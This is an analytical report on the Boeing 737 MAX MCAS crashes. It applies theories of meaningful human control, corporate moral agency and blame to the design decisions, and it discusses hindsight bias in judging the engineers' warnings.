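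The 737 MAX resembled Uber's test car as a product. In both, the software responded badly to a situation that its design did not properly allow for, and the company expected a person to step in within seconds. But Uber's car did too little about a real danger, while MCAS did too much about a false one. Vasquez also knew that the car was experimental and that her job was to watch it, whereas the Lion Air pilots did not know that MCAS existed.

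These differences affect which safeguards would help. A right to go straight to the launch director might have saved Challenger, because Thiokol's engineers had already decided what they wanted NASA to do. It would have been less useful to the Boeing engineer who asked about a single sensor in December 2015, because that engineer first needed someone to find out the answer. All four cases are known because people died, so they cannot show how often an ignored concern turns out to be harmless.

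## Whether MCAS was under meaningful human control

MCAS pushed the nose down on both accident flights while the pilots were trying to raise it. Nobody at Boeing or the FAA wanted that, although Boeing had chosen the conditions under which MCAS would act. To decide whether anyone controlled MCAS, we need a definition of control that covers machines acting without a command. John McDermid, an engineer who works on the safety of autonomous systems, argued in the University of York's *Accidental autonomy* (2019) that MCAS was in effect such a machine because it made decisions about stalls without involving the pilots, even if Boeing never thought of it that way.

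### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Many governments agreed that people should stay in control of such weapons, but nobody had a detailed account of what that meant. Keeping a person "in the loop" is not enough for control, since that person might do no more than press a button when a light comes on.

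Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven based their account of meaningful human control on guidance control, which requires that the process leading to an act respond to reasons and be the agent's own. Because people increasingly act through machines, the account includes the machine in that process, along with the operators, interfaces, training and rules around it. Responsiveness to reasons then becomes the tracking condition, and ownership becomes the tracing condition. A system that fails either condition is not under meaningful human control.

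They take the idea of tracking from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a belief counts as knowledge only if the person would hold it if it were true and would not hold it if it were false. One of their examples is software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It sorted new pictures correctly, but only by tracking the snow that most of the wolves stood in, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. An automated system has to track both the relevant facts in its surroundings and the relevant moral reasons of human beings, so that its behaviour would change if either were different.

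Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately blame them for those effects.

Someone can have this kind of control from far away and years in advance, and having it does not guarantee good behaviour. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. The commander is guilty because the weapon is under the commander's control. A finding that Boeing controlled MCAS would therefore not count in the company's favour.

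### One false reading

With a working sensor, MCAS acted when the angle of attack was high and stayed inactive when it was not. On the Lion Air flight, the sensor read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS acted as though the aircraft were close to a stall. It had always tracked one sensor's reading rather than the actual angle of attack, much as the wolf software tracked snow. On most flights the sensor was right, so the difference did not show.

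No device is right every time, so a single wrong response does not prove a failure of tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that designers may need to set a reasonable threshold, but they do not specify one. Aviation's hazard classes do, and the threshold for catastrophic failures is 10,000 times stricter than the one for major failures. Boeing classified a false MCAS activation as "major" because it expected pilots to stop it within seconds. Whether MCAS tracked the facts well enough therefore depends on what pilots could actually do.

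Boeing could reply that the pilots were part of the system. That is a fair reading of the theory, which allows designers to improve tracking by changing a machine's surroundings. For example, a self-driving car that deals badly with cyclists can still be under control if it has its own lane. If pilots recognised a false activation and cut power to the stabilizer's motor, the aircraft as a whole would respond to the true angle of attack. The crew on the evening before the Lion Air crash did this.

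A person who takes over from a machine needs knowledge and time, as McDermid points out. The Lion Air crew did not know that MCAS existed. The Ethiopian crew knew about the FAA's directive, but the aircraft was soon flying too fast for them to turn the hand wheel. Boeing might have met the tracking condition by making MCAS compare the MAX's two AOA sensors, or perhaps by providing good training and a clear alert. It did neither, so MCAS did not meet the condition by any standard strict enough for a failure that can destroy an aircraft.

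### Whose reasons shaped the design

It is harder to say whether MCAS tracked human reasons, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not specify whose reasons count. A system may disregard its operator's reasons and still be under meaningful human control if it sufficiently tracks those of its designers or legislators. One way to find out whose reasons shaped MCAS is to look at how Boeing responded to each group's.

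| Reason | Boeing's response before the crashes |
|---|---|
| The control column had to feel right in a wind-up turn | Created MCAS |
| The aircraft handled poorly near a stall at low speed | Raised the limit on MCAS from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees |
| A "new function" might lead to more pilot training | Presented MCAS as an addition to Speed Trim |
| MCAS worked against a pilot's trim on a test flight | Raised the angle at which MCAS would act |
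| One false sensor reading could set MCAS off | None |

Boeing promptly changed the design of MCAS for reasons of handling and certification. Engineers and test pilots could get the software changed by complaining about how the aircraft flew, but asking what would happen if the sensor data were wrong did not lead to a change. The cost of training influenced how Boeing described MCAS, though there is no direct evidence that cost also explains why the system relied on a single sensor.

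MCAS was not under the control of Boeing's managers, even though their reasons shaped the software and the design process served those reasons well. The commander in the weapons example gets the intended result, but no manager wanted MCAS to act on a false reading. What the software did on the accident flights served nobody's reasons, including the managers'. The 2021 criminal settlement alone cost Boeing about six times the most it could have owed Southwest over simulator training.

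### Near and distant reasons

Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later tried to make tracking more precise by placing reasons on a scale of proximity. Veluwenkamp (2022) quotes their example of a car that steers right. The driver may intend to leave the motorway, get home, go to bed early and do well at work the next day, and all of these intentions explain the turn. Near reasons are simpler and usually closer in time to the action, while distant ones include plans, values and social norms. Baum and colleagues stress that a machine can respond perfectly to near reasons and still fail to track distant ones.

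Each time the Lion Air captain pressed the trim switch, the nose came up as intended, and then MCAS pushed it down again. The aircraft tracked the captain's near reason, to raise the nose, more than 20 times in a row, but it failed to track the distant reason, which was to stay in the air.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest, as an illustration, that a system might act on a near reason only if it does not conflict with a more distant one. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, retells their story of Lucy, who chooses to drive her automated car herself. When she fails to slow down for an obstruction, the car takes over and avoids it. MCAS gave a similar priority to keeping the nose from rising too far, and on the MAX the pilots could not stop it by pulling on the column. That priority would be defensible if the angle of attack really were high. But when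 the reading was false, MCAS worked against pilots who were right, so ranking distant reasons above near ones is dangerous in a machine that may be acting on false data.

A reason's distance is also a poor guide to its importance. Avoiding a crash and keeping training cheap were both distant reasons. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes a third, keeping the MAX's handling consistent with that of earlier 737s. Boeing's design served some distant reasons very well, so it would be inaccurate to say that the design went wrong by neglecting them in favour of near ones.

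### Reasons that count and reasons that move people

Veluwenkamp's distinction between normative and motivating reasons is more useful. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of doing something. A motivating reason is what moves a person to act, usually a belief together with a desire. Suppose Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. If it is not going to rain, she has a motivating reason but no normative one. Both near and distant reasons can be normative or motivating.

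Earlier writers on meaningful human control mostly described tracking in terms of intentions and plans, which belong with motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp argues that this is a mistake. Theories of guidance control are meant to explain why, for example, a person with an irresistible addiction lacks control. The addict acts on motivating reasons, namely the desire for the drug and the belief that taking it will satisfy that desire, but cannot act on the good reasons for stopping. If the theory of meaningful human control owes its appeal to such theories, it too has to be about good reasons rather than motivating ones.

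Boeing's assumption about pilots closely fits the umbrella example. People at Boeing left the design alone because they believed that crews would stop a false activation in a few seconds. The belief was wrong, so the normative reason they thought they had did not exist. The danger of relying on a single sensor counted in favour of a redesign whether or not it moved anyone. Cheaper training was also a real reason, because it saved airlines money, but it was a much weaker one than the risk of losing an aircraft.

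This helps determine whose reasons count, but Veluwenkamp points out that many normative reasons are the same for everybody. If a faulty sensor could kill the passengers, that was a reason for the engineer who asked about it, for the chief project engineer and for the FAA. Tracking can then show that MCAS failed to respond to a reason, but not who is responsible, because everyone had the same reason. Defenders of the theory could deny that any reasons are shared, which would conflict with many moral theories, including classical utilitarianism. They could instead return to motivating reasons, but they would then lose the support of the theories of guidance control. Veluwenkamp prefers to use tracing alone to determine who is responsible.

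Baum and colleagues answer that roles can tie a shared reason to a particular person. Everyone at Boeing had a reason to care about a faulty sensor, but only an AR had the job of checking the design on the FAA's behalf. This works when the company has given someone the relevant role, but it helps less when a question about sensors falls outside everyone's role.

### When reasons do not settle the choice

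Everything so far assumes that the reasons, properly weighed, favoured one design. Kozlovski objects that they often do not. Someone choosing between becoming a lawyer and becoming a clarinettist may find that neither is better, without thinking them exactly equal. If the two were exactly equal, a small pay rise for the lawyer would settle the choice, but it would not. If such cases are common, a system cannot simply compute the right response to all the relevant reasons, even if it tracks only normative ones.

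Some choices about MCAS may have been like this. If the software switches itself off when two sensors disagree, the pilots have an aircraft that handles less smoothly near a stall. A third source of data would keep MCAS available but add complexity and new ways to fail. Good engineers could disagree about which design is better, and about whether to solve the original problem with software at all.

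The choice between one sensor and two was different, because no plausible weighing of the reasons makes the one-sensor design of 2016 one of several acceptable options. By then a single false reading could repeatedly move the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees. The MAX already carried a second AOA sensor, and Boeing had compared at least two in the tanker's version of MCAS. Money and lives have no common unit, but Kozlovski notes that people can often compare things without one. For example, an immigration policy that rejects applicants because of their names is less just than one with fair quotas, although nobody can measure justice.

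Kozlovski also asks how fully an AI system must explain a recommendation before the person who follows it can be accountable for the result. A partial explanation may be enough, because the aim is mainly to rule out clearly bad reasons for the decision. Justifying the decision to others requires a fuller explanation. In another of his examples, an AI meal planner recommends a banana over a pear because the banana is creamy, which is a reason to eat the banana but does not explain why the planner rejected the pear. The minutes of Boeing's June 2016 meeting have the same defect. They record the remark that MCAS was "small in comparison" with other systems as a reason to keep the design, but they do not compare keeping it with changing it.

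### Knowledge without authority, authority without knowledge

Tracing responsibility has to go back past the pilots to the people who designed and approved MCAS. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that operators should check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must not make this check unduly difficult. Boeing had left MCAS out of the manual, so the Lion Air crew could not make this check.

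Several people at Boeing understood part of the danger, including the engineers who had asked about faulty data and the authorized representatives (ARs) who had handled the record of a test pilot's slow reaction, but none of them could order a redesign. Teal, the chief project engineer, could have ordered one, but he told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that he knew none of this when he approved the more powerful version of MCAS.

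The tracing condition does not mention authority, so if it is read literally, an engineer who understood the danger and expected to share the blame would satisfy it even with no power to remove the danger. That cannot be the intention, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want tracing to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent harm. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) add that people's responsibility should not exceed their authority, and that their authority should not exceed their ability, which includes having the necessary information and time. They warn against a manager who has the final say over whom to hire but merely signs off on a computer's recommendations. Teal's authority similarly exceeded his ability, while the engineers lacked the authority to act on all they knew.

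Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also want the link between people and machines to be traceable in both directions. An investigator should be able to trace a harmful outcome back to the decisions that led to it. Boeing does fairly well here, since the House Committee could name the two people who approved the redesign and the date they approved it. In the other direction, the people making a decision should be aware of their responsibility for what may follow. Teal presumably knew that he was responsible for the aircraft, but he did not know what he was putting at risk.

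Teal arguably still met the condition, because it requires a person only to understand the system or be "in the position to understand" it, and he could have asked how many sensors MCAS used. But if being able to ask is enough, almost any senior engineer meets the condition and it rules out very little, while if only actual knowledge counts, managers can avoid meeting it by deliberately staying ignorant. A sensible middle standard is what an ordinary, careful inquiry would have revealed. The redesign removed the requirement for a high G-force, so it was natural to ask what would still prevent a false activation, and it was easy to find out that MCAS relied on a single sensor. One test pilot's slow reaction in 2012 was harder to find, although it was in Boeing's own documents. By this standard, Teal was in a position to understand the main weakness, and Boeing came closer to satisfying the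 tracing condition than his testimony suggests.

### Two approvers who never meet

On the stricter reading, nobody at Boeing had both the knowledge and the authority, so it matters whether knowledge spread over several people can satisfy the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that there is a responsibility gap in a similar case. Programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Together they have everything the condition requires, but no single person has all of it.

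*Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) interprets the theory as satisfied if both conditions hold for some of the people involved. This is a reasonable reading, and it means that most of the people who work on an aircraft can be ignorant of MCAS. It does not mean that different people's partial understanding can be combined to meet the conditions, as two changes to the story show.

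Suppose first that a single approver had known on 30 March 2016 that MCAS would use one sensor, that it could act repeatedly, and that a test pilot had already failed to counter it. Suppose this person had accepted responsibility for the consequences and signed. The tracing condition would then be satisfied. MCAS would still not be under meaningful human control, because the aircraft would be the same and would still fail to track the facts, but someone would have had a real opportunity to refuse.

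Suppose that the design needs two signatures from people who never meet. One approver knows that MCAS uses a single sensor but believes that pilots always react within four seconds. The other knows about the 10-second reaction but believes that MCAS compares two sensors. Each has a good reason to sign, because their false belief makes the danger they know about look manageable. Together they have enough information to reject the design, but neither can see that. The tracing condition fails, and adding a third approver who also has only part of the information would not help.

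If the two compare notes over lunch, both become fully informed and each satisfies the condition. It doesn't matter how many people hold the knowledge, as long as at least one person who can act on it has all of it. This is a realistic demand, because an approver does not need to understand every part of an airliner, which nobody does. Teal could have learned from a single page what data MCAS used, how far it could move the stabilizer and what had happened when a pilot responded slowly.

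### Whether this is only bad engineering

An engineer might object that this philosophy was unnecessary. MCAS had a single point of failure, and Boeing put that failure in the wrong hazard class and had not tested its assumptions about pilots. *A Promise Theoretic Account of the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm Affair* (2020) distinguishes faults, where a component cannot do what it promises, from flaws, where the promise was inappropriate. In those terms, the broken sensor had a fault, and MCAS, which did what its designers had specified, had a flaw. That diagnosis leads to the same repair, comparing both sensors, without a theory of control.

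The objection largely succeeds against the tracking condition. Aviation's hazard classes had to supply the threshold for tracking the facts, and ordinary moral reasoning had to supply the judgement that safety outweighed training costs. Defenders can reply that the MAX did not count as bad engineering under the official standards, but this shows only that the standards needed to be better.

Tracing is harder to dismiss. An aircraft approved by one informed person would be identical, including its software, to one approved by two people who each had only part of the information. An engineering analysis would find the same flaw in both. But in the first case someone knowingly accepted the danger, and in the second nobody was able to see it, which matters both for blame and for preventing a repetition. A company may also build a safe product that none of its approvers understood, and inspecting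 the product would not reveal that its safety was partly luck.

The theory also leads to requirements that someone can check, and researchers have begun to measure parts of it. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) compares two ways of sharing control between driver and car in a partially automated driving experiment, using measurements of behaviour and questionnaires about how much control drivers felt they had. That study deals with one driver and one machine. A company needs a different but simple test to check whether knowledge has reached the right person. Before Teal signed, a colleague could have asked him how many sensors MCAS used and what would happen if one of them was wrong.

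## Whether a company that ignores its engineers can be blamed

Judge O'Connor called Boeing's offence possibly the deadliest corporate crime in US history, a description that treats the company itself as a wrongdoer. But if blame requires the capacity to respond to reasons, the companies that listen least seem to have the best excuse. The argument runs as follows:

1. An agent deserves blame for ignoring a reason only if it was able to respond to reasons of that kind.
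2. A company learns of most safety reasons from its staff. If nothing its engineers say can change what it does, it is unable to respond to the reasons they raise.
3. Such a company therefore does not deserve blame for ignoring those reasons.
4. Responsiveness comes in degrees, so the deafer a company is to its engineers, the less blame it deserves.

Suppose two companies sell the infusion pump that delivers 55 when a nurse types 5. At one, managers read the tester's report and ship the pump anyway. At the other, reports go to a mailbox that nobody has opened in years. Patients are in equal danger, but the argument implies that only the first company is to blame, so a company could avoid blame by leaving its reports unread.

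Morrison, Mota and Wilhelm come close to stating this puzzle in *Relationships, Authority, and Reasons*. They imagine ImpactCo, a charity that runs good schools and learns that a staff member has sexually abused pupils. Most people at ImpactCo cannot imagine putting anything before its survival, so it covers up the abuse. In their view, ImpactCo is not a moral agent, because it can consider the victims only as a threat to its work. An organization that could recognize the children's claim but disregarded it would be a moral agent behaving immorally.

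One reply is that responsibility does not require the ability to act and intend. *From Moral Agency to Collective Wrongs* grants that groups cannot act and intend in the sense critics mean, but holds that only a Kantian notion of moral responsibility requires this. That may preserve some form of collective responsibility. But anyone who drops the requirement for companies has to explain why people who don't meet it, such as a sleepwalker who breaks a window, should still be excused.

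### What Boeing was able to do

A person who could heed a warning but ignores it has no excuse, and the same may be true of a company. Boeing created MCAS to meet a certification requirement, redesigned it to improve handling near a stall, and used at least two angle-of-attack sensors on its military tanker. If Boeing could change the software and already knew a safer way to build it, then it apparently could have made MCAS safer on the MAX but failed to do so.

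These facts show that Boeing had the technical ability, which nobody disputes. But blame requires that the MAX programme's process for handling concerns could have responded to a concern of this sort, because Fischer and Ravizza hold the actual mechanism fixed when they ask what an agent would have done. The tanker was a different programme for a different customer, so it is better evidence of what Boeing knew than of how the MAX programme worked.

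The 2016 redesign is better evidence, because it happened on the MAX itself. But Boeing was responding to a problem pilots had already felt in flight. A process may reliably address problems that people have observed but never those they only predict. Such a process would resemble Tony, who sees other people's pain as a reason not to slap them but doesn't see your pain as a reason not to slap you.

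At the meeting of 22 June 2016, the same people considered two concerns about MCAS. They changed the software so that it would not work against a pilot's trim, but they did not change it after discussing false data. The engineers were therefore able to reach people who could get MCAS changed, and those people understood the question about false data well enough to give reasons for dismissing it. This suggests some ability to recognise the reason for a change. It is less clear that they could have acted on it, since the remedy was a second sensor and not an "easy fix".

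A few cases would settle the matter if, in each, a MAX engineer had raised a failure that had not yet happened and the programme had accepted a costly change because of it. Managers rejected the synthetic airspeed indicator over its cost and the risk of simulator training. That is some evidence that they could not respond to such concerns, but one refusal does not prove that they were incapable of agreeing. The new software that Boeing prepared after the Lion Air crash is little evidence that they could, because responding only after a fatal crash is like Fred leaving the house because it is on fire.

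On this evidence, Boeing had a limited ability to respond to its engineers' concerns, and it deserves a good deal of blame for leaving MCAS as it was. Blaming a company for failing to use an ability it had does not work for the pump maker that never opens its mailbox, because that company cannot respond. It also does not solve the most awkward part of the puzzle, which is that a company with less ability to respond still gets less blame.

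### Blame for becoming deaf

A drunk driver who cannot brake in time may still be to blame, because the driver chose to drink and then to drive. Similarly, somebody at the pump maker decided that reports should go to a mailbox that nobody had to read. A company may therefore be to blame for its earlier choices about structure, incentives and reporting lines.

This argument works only if the company could still respond to reasons when it made the choice, and if that choice foreseeably led it to ignore its engineers later. Boeing's contract with Southwest shows how hard this can be to establish. Boeing could foresee in 2011 that the penalty would make it reluctant to accept simulator training. But the leaders of the MAX programme said they were largely unaware of the contract, so any effect on MCAS probably came through the wider goal of Level B training. Boeing's reporting lines are also doubtful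 grounds for blame. Engineers answered to the heads of their specialities, which may have kept the question about a single sensor from Teal. But specialists need supervisors who understand their work, and organising a company this way for that reason is not obviously wrong.

Boeing's 2016 survey of its authorized representatives is more promising evidence. The survey's findings on undue pressure gave Boeing reason to think that some concerns might not be getting through. A company that receives such a result and changes nothing is choosing to remain uninformed, so it can be blamed regardless of who set up its reporting lines years before. Blaming Boeing on this ground would require knowing what it did with the results and whether the pressure affected the people who worked on MCAS.

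Sometimes there is no such choice. If a company was already unresponsive to its engineers' concerns when it settled on its structure, we have to look for an earlier choice, which may have been made by the founders as individuals rather than by the company. Other organizations become unresponsive gradually. Each of the committees that considered GM's ignition switch may have had a sensible purpose, and Vaughan describes how NASA came to accept burned O-rings through steps that each seemed reasonable.

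Appealing to earlier choices also changes what the company is to blame for. The pump maker's fault is that it stopped listening, which would have been a fault even if no key had ever worn out. This removes the perverse incentive, because a company that stops receiving warnings to avoid blame is to blame from the day it does so. The less able a company has made itself to take in warnings, the less blame it deserves for ignoring a particular one, and the more it deserves for having made itself that way. A company that could never take in warnings, and never had a chance to find that out, would not be to blame for either, but the people who set it up might be.

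### A vote that goes against its own premises

So far this report has spoken of what Boeing could do and what it chose, which may be only shorthand for what Leverkuhn, Teal and their colleagues did. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that companies can be agents in their own right, because a group's judgements can differ from those of its members.

An invented design review illustrates their argument. Nothing in the record suggests that anyone at Boeing voted like this. Three reviewers agree that the company should redesign the software if, and only if, the sensor may fail and pilots may react too slowly. They vote as follows:

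| Reviewer | The sensor may fail | Pilots may react too slowly | Redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer is consistent. Ben opposes the redesign because he trusts the pilots, and Carla opposes it because she trusts the sensor. But a majority accepts each premise and a majority votes against the redesign, even though everyone agrees that the two premises together require it.

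The group needs a rule to avoid contradicting itself. If it votes on the premises and draws the conclusion from them, the company redesigns software that two of its three reviewers would have left alone. If it votes only on the conclusion, the company keeps the design, even though most of its reviewers accept each of the premises for changing it. The design therefore depends on the voting rule as well as the reviewers' opinions. Voting on the premises can even produce a result that no reviewer supports. Suppose the reviewers must also agree that the change is affordable, and each of them answers no to a different one of the three questions. The company is then committed to a redesign that all three reject.

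List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. Suppose a group settles each of several connected questions using only its members' votes on that question, and gives every member equal weight. Roughly speaking, no such rule can guarantee that the group's judgements will be complete and consistent, even when every member's opinions are consistent.

This bears on blame because the members may all have an excuse. Suppose the group votes only on the conclusion, and the aircraft crashes after a sensor fails and the pilots react slowly. Ben was wrong about the pilots and Carla about the sensor, but each may have had good grounds. Unlike the two approvers who never meet, these reviewers are in the same room and could pool what they know. The procedure is weak because it lets two separate doubts defeat a conclusion that the majority's views support.

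*Corporate Moral Agency at the Convenience of Ethics and Law* (Caulfield and Laufer, 2019) describes a reply that sceptics could make. Members know that the group will combine their votes, so they can vote with the result in mind. If the group votes on the premises, Ben can prevent the redesign by pretending to trust the sensor, and the outcome is then his doing. This reply works if Ben knows the voting rule and can guess how the others will vote. It does not cover cases where everyone votes sincerely, and it would be odd to blame reviewers for answering honestly.

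Engineers seldom vote on a design, but a company's decisions can differ from what its members want in other ways. Björnsson and Hess (2017), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, point out that subordinates often prepare the proposals a board considers. A board of committed environmentalists may then approve a polluting plan because it never saw the cleaner options. By his own account, Teal was in a similar position when he approved the MCAS redesign.

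### Whether companies are moral agents

A company needs more than judgements of its own to be a moral agent, since even a dog has judgements of a sort. Many philosophers think a moral agent must also be capable of guilt about its own wrongs and indignation at the wrongs of others. Björnsson and Hess argue that if companies can have beliefs and goals at all, they can have the equivalent of both emotions. Their argument rests on what guilt does. It keeps attention on the wrong, leads to apology and repair, and changes future conduct, without the wrongdoer first calculating what a penalty would cost.

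Their example is Acme, an invented chemical company that a competitor accuses of polluting a river. After a brief investigation, the board votes that Acme is responsible. Acme reprimands managers, hires a consultant to find the cause and starts an expensive assessment of the damage, and its employees become more careful. All this can happen even if no individual employee believes Acme did anything wrong. A fuller investigation then finds that the competitor caused the pollution. Acme withdraws its apologies and considers how to retaliate, which is the corporate equivalent of indignation.

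Some critics think it matters that human guilt is painful. Shoemaker (2019), in *Blameworthy but Unblamable*, holds that companies can produce blameworthy actions but lack the capacities that would make them fitting targets of angry blame. Amy Sepinwall goes further and argues that a company is not blameworthy, even if it is a moral agent, because it cannot feel guilt. Björnsson and Hess reply that a company that tries to change its values comes into conflict with its own habits and commitments, and that it wants to avoid this disruption much as a person wants to avoid pain. The disruption is a reasonable substitute for pain if the point of guilt is to change conduct, but it will not satisfy people who want a wrongdoer to suffer.

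A company's motive is harder to establish in practice. An apology that lawyers drafted to protect the share price might look exactly like Acme's. Expensive changes that continue after the public has lost interest would be better evidence. If prosecutors were right about Boeing's factories between 2021 and 2023, Boeing fell well short of that standard.

A company whose board doesn't hear its engineers' concerns is a problem for this account too. Acme can respond to the pollution only because the news reaches its board, and Björnsson and Hess accept that some companies lack the necessary mechanisms. They suggest that it may still make sense to express indignation at these companies, because pressure can prompt them to build those mechanisms. Pettit makes a similar point about parents who hold a teenager responsible for damage at a party before the teenager is fully able to prevent it.

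Morrison and colleagues would not count this as real blame. They follow the philosopher Stephen Darwall in holding that resentment adopted because it is useful is not resentment, and is closer to scolding a dog to train it. They base moral agency on relationships, so they consider a company a moral agent if people can resent it, if they can start a dialogue by expressing that resentment, and if the company can give weight to their claims because of who is making them and not merely because ignoring them would be expensive. They do not say whether any real company meets these conditions.

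Morrison and colleagues' account is useful here because it makes moral agency depend on details that outsiders can check. People need a forum to address a company, and that forum has to connect with the company's decisions. Hiring someone to read complaints on social media is not enough unless that person must pass them on to those who govern the company. Morrison and colleagues also want companies to make whistleblowing easier. An engineer who warns of a danger speaks partly for passengers, who don't attend design reviews, so a company that has no way to take in its engineers' warnings may be cut off from the passengers' claims as well. That is a good reason to repair the channel, but it brings back the puzzle, because on this account a company with no working channel is not a moral agent.

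Velasquez (2003), in *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility*, rejects the idea that a company is a separate moral agent. He argues that individual members are always causally responsible for what a company does, and that its intentions are only "as if" intentions, as when someone says that a plant wants more light. He also says that a central argument for corporate agency rests on the fallacy of division, the mistake of assuming that whatever is true of a whole is true of its parts. A crowd can surround a building although nobody in it can do so alone, but this does not make the crowd an additional agent. A sceptic can say the same of the design review, where the verdict came from three people and a rule that people chose.

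Velasquez is right that a company acts only through people. But people can cause harm without being at fault, and Ben and Carla may both have acted reasonably. Defenders of corporate agency blame the company in such cases. Velasquez can say that several people contributed to a disaster and none of them deserves much blame, which is uncomfortable but not absurd.

Caulfield and Laufer complain that many defenders of corporate moral agency begin with the wish to hold companies responsible and then shape the philosophy to fit. They do not call the idea itself implausible. Pettit, for example, starts from a "responsibility deficit", the blame that seems to go missing if only individuals can bear it. The objection applies equally to the puzzle of the deaf company, because not wanting such a company to escape blame is not evidence that it deserves any.

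They would rather start with what companies ought to do beforehand, and ask whether a company has any duties beyond those of its members. If Boeing had a duty not to sell an aircraft that one faulty sensor could bring down, that duty gave everyone who approved the design a reason to object. If all those people had done their duty, it is hard to name one that would have been left for the company. The best candidate is the duty to bring scattered knowledge together, but even that could be an executive's job.

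*Should Corporations Have the Right to Vote?* (Hasnas, 2018) raises a problem for Pettit's view. It argues that if companies have the autonomy, moral judgement and self-control that moral agency requires, then a liberal democracy should let them vote. Defenders of Pettit's view could answer that the right to vote depends on more than moral agency, but they would have to say what else it depends on.

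### If only liability remains

Even if the sceptics are right, courts could still make companies pay without finding them at fault. In Caulfield and Laufer's example, a company pays when an employee mops a floor carelessly and a customer is hurt. They add that in 1909 the US Supreme Court accepted that companies could be criminally liable as a matter of public policy, without seriously considering moral agency. Morrison and colleagues likewise regard most corporate punishment as a way of changing behaviour, so a company cannot escape it by making sure it is not a moral agent. The pump maker with the unopened mailbox would pay like any other company, and the puzzle would not arise.

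If liability were only a cost, we could no longer judge that the company had done wrong. Suppose a second sensor would cost a manufacturer $100 million across its fleet, and the company expects to pay $80 million in damages without one. Leaving the sensor out would be cheaper, and there would be nothing more to hold against the company. Legislators could raise the damages until they exceeded the cost of the sensor, which might protect passengers just as well. But they could not say that the company had owed passengers the sensor all along, only that its managers had.

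If companies cannot do wrong, victims would lose something as well. Naoise Connolly Ryan, who was widowed by the crash, wanted a jury's judgment and not just money, but on this view Boeing's admission of responsibility settled only who would pay. Relatives could still demand explanations and apologies from the people who ran the company. But if each person had made a small or excusable mistake, as in the design review, the relatives would have nobody to resent.

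Not punishing companies would be fairer in some ways. Hasnas (2019) argues that punishing a company is unjust because it harms people who did nothing wrong, such as shareholders. This objection is weaker against compensation, which victims need whether or not anyone deserves to suffer. According to Caulfield and Laufer, Velasquez also worries that holding companies accountable will distract from holding individuals accountable. The MAX case partly supports this worry, since Boeing settled the criminal case for large sums while prosecutors charged only one person, whom a jury acquitted.

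## What engineers, managers, pilots and regulators can be blamed for

The people in and around a company can do wrong, whether or not the company itself can. How much blame each person deserves for a hazard depends partly on how clearly they recognised it, and it is too simple to say that Boeing's engineers "knew" about the hazard MCAS posed.

### Questions, suspicions, beliefs and evidence

A tester who asks whether a pump's keys wear out may have no opinion. One who suspects that they do takes the possibility seriously but might not bet on it, while one who believes that they do would bet on it. People can also have evidence of a hazard without believing the hazard exists, for instance if they file a test result without thinking about what it means.

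Blame does not require knowledge in the strict sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) retells the philosopher Gideon Rosen's story of a man named Dorfman, who buys arsenic from a notorious liar and poisons his wife with it. Dorfman believes the powder is arsenic but has no good grounds for this, so he doesn't know it, yet he is no less guilty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* adds that the mental state required for blame may be a degree of confidence, or only the capacity to form one.

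The MCAS emails and documents fall at different points on this range:

| Date | What someone wrote or recorded | State |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | One test pilot reacted too slowly. Should the hazard class be higher? | Evidence and a suspicion |
| December 2015 | Is MCAS vulnerable to a single sensor failure? | A question |
| June 2016 | What happens when the sensor data are faulty? | A question, perhaps a suspicion |
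| June 2016 | A pilot could end up in a large mistrim, but this isn't a safety issue | Belief in the mechanism but not in the danger |
| 2015 to 2018 | A slow reaction was catastrophic in the simulator | Evidence |

None of these messages shows that anyone at Boeing believed, before the first crash, that MCAS was likely to destroy an aircraft. Staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure call the December 2015 question "remarkably prophetic", but whoever asked it was not making a prediction.

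How clearly someone must recognise a hazard depends on what they are expected to do about it. A question justifies looking up the answer, which might take an hour, a suspicion can justify a simulator test, and stopping a programme requires evidence. The engineer who asked about a single sensor can't be blamed for failing to stop the MAX, but somebody should have found out the answer.

### Hindsight

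People looked for all of this evidence because two aircraft had crashed, which seriously weakens it. The House Committee received an estimated 600,000 pages of records, and its staff already knew that a false sensor reading had set off MCAS. The same files may well contain worried questions about pumps, wiring and doors that never caused problems, and nobody has had a reason to quote those. Challenger, the GM switch and Uber's test car also drew attention because of accidents, so none of the four cases shows how often disasters follow warnings.

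Knowing the outcome also changes how likely it seems to have been. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, with four possible outcomes. People who were not told how it ended put the chance of a British victory at 34 percent on average, while those told that the British had won put it at 57 percent. The effect persisted when Fischhoff then asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome.

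In 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski found a similar effect on judgements of negligence. They asked participants about a city that could pay for an extra precaution against flooding. Of those asked before any flood, 24 percent thought the risk justified the expense. Of those told that a flood had happened, 57 percent found the city negligent for not taking the precaution. Warning participants about hindsight made little difference.

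Anyone who reads the MCAS emails today is in the position of the second group. The people who received the question "are we vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures" probably saw it as one technical query among many, but it is hard to read it that way now.

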